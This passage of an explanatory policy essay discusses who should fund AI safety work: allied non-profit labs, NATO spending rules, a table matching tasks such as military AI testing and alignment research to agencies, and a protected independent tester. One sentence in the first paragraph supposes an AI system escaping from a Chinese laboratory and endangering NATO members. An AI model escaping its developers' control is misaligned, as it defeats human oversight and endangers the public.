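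Allies could also share the work. Yoshua Bengio wants democracies to jointly fund a network of non-profit laboratories, partly so that no single government can turn the results into a weapon. NATO's rules would help a little, because a member's contributions to NATO's common funds count towards the 3.5% for core defence. A minister could therefore count money she spent on a joint AI centre through NATO, even if the same money wouldn't qualify when given to her own civil-defence agency. But a NATO centre would find it hard to work with China, which matters because a system that escaped from a Chinese laboratory would endanger NATO's members too.

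The arguments about secrecy, trust and the Pentagon's interests point to different spenders for different jobs.

| Work | Best spender | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Securing military networks and checking military AI | The armed forces, with an independent tester | Nobody else has the access |
| Watching rival states' AI | Intelligence agencies | The work is secret anyway |
| Testing commercial models | A civil institute with some security-cleared staff | Companies need to trust it, and others need the results |
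| Repairing civilian software and preparing for outbreaks | Civil cyber and health agencies | They already work with the hospitals and water companies |
| Alignment research | Grants that outside experts award, from either budget | Researchers everywhere need the findings |

Only the work in the top two rows clearly needs military or intelligence agencies in charge, and it protects the public mostly indirectly. A government could pay for the work in the other three rows with defence money, but it would do better to let civilians spend it.

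The independent tester in the top row would need legal protection. Congress created an independent testing office for ordinary weapons in 1983 because it didn't trust the armed services to judge their own weapons, and had the office report to Congress as well as to the defence secretary. In May 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff from 94 to 46. A similar office for AI could be cut just as easily unless Congress set a minimum staff size in law.
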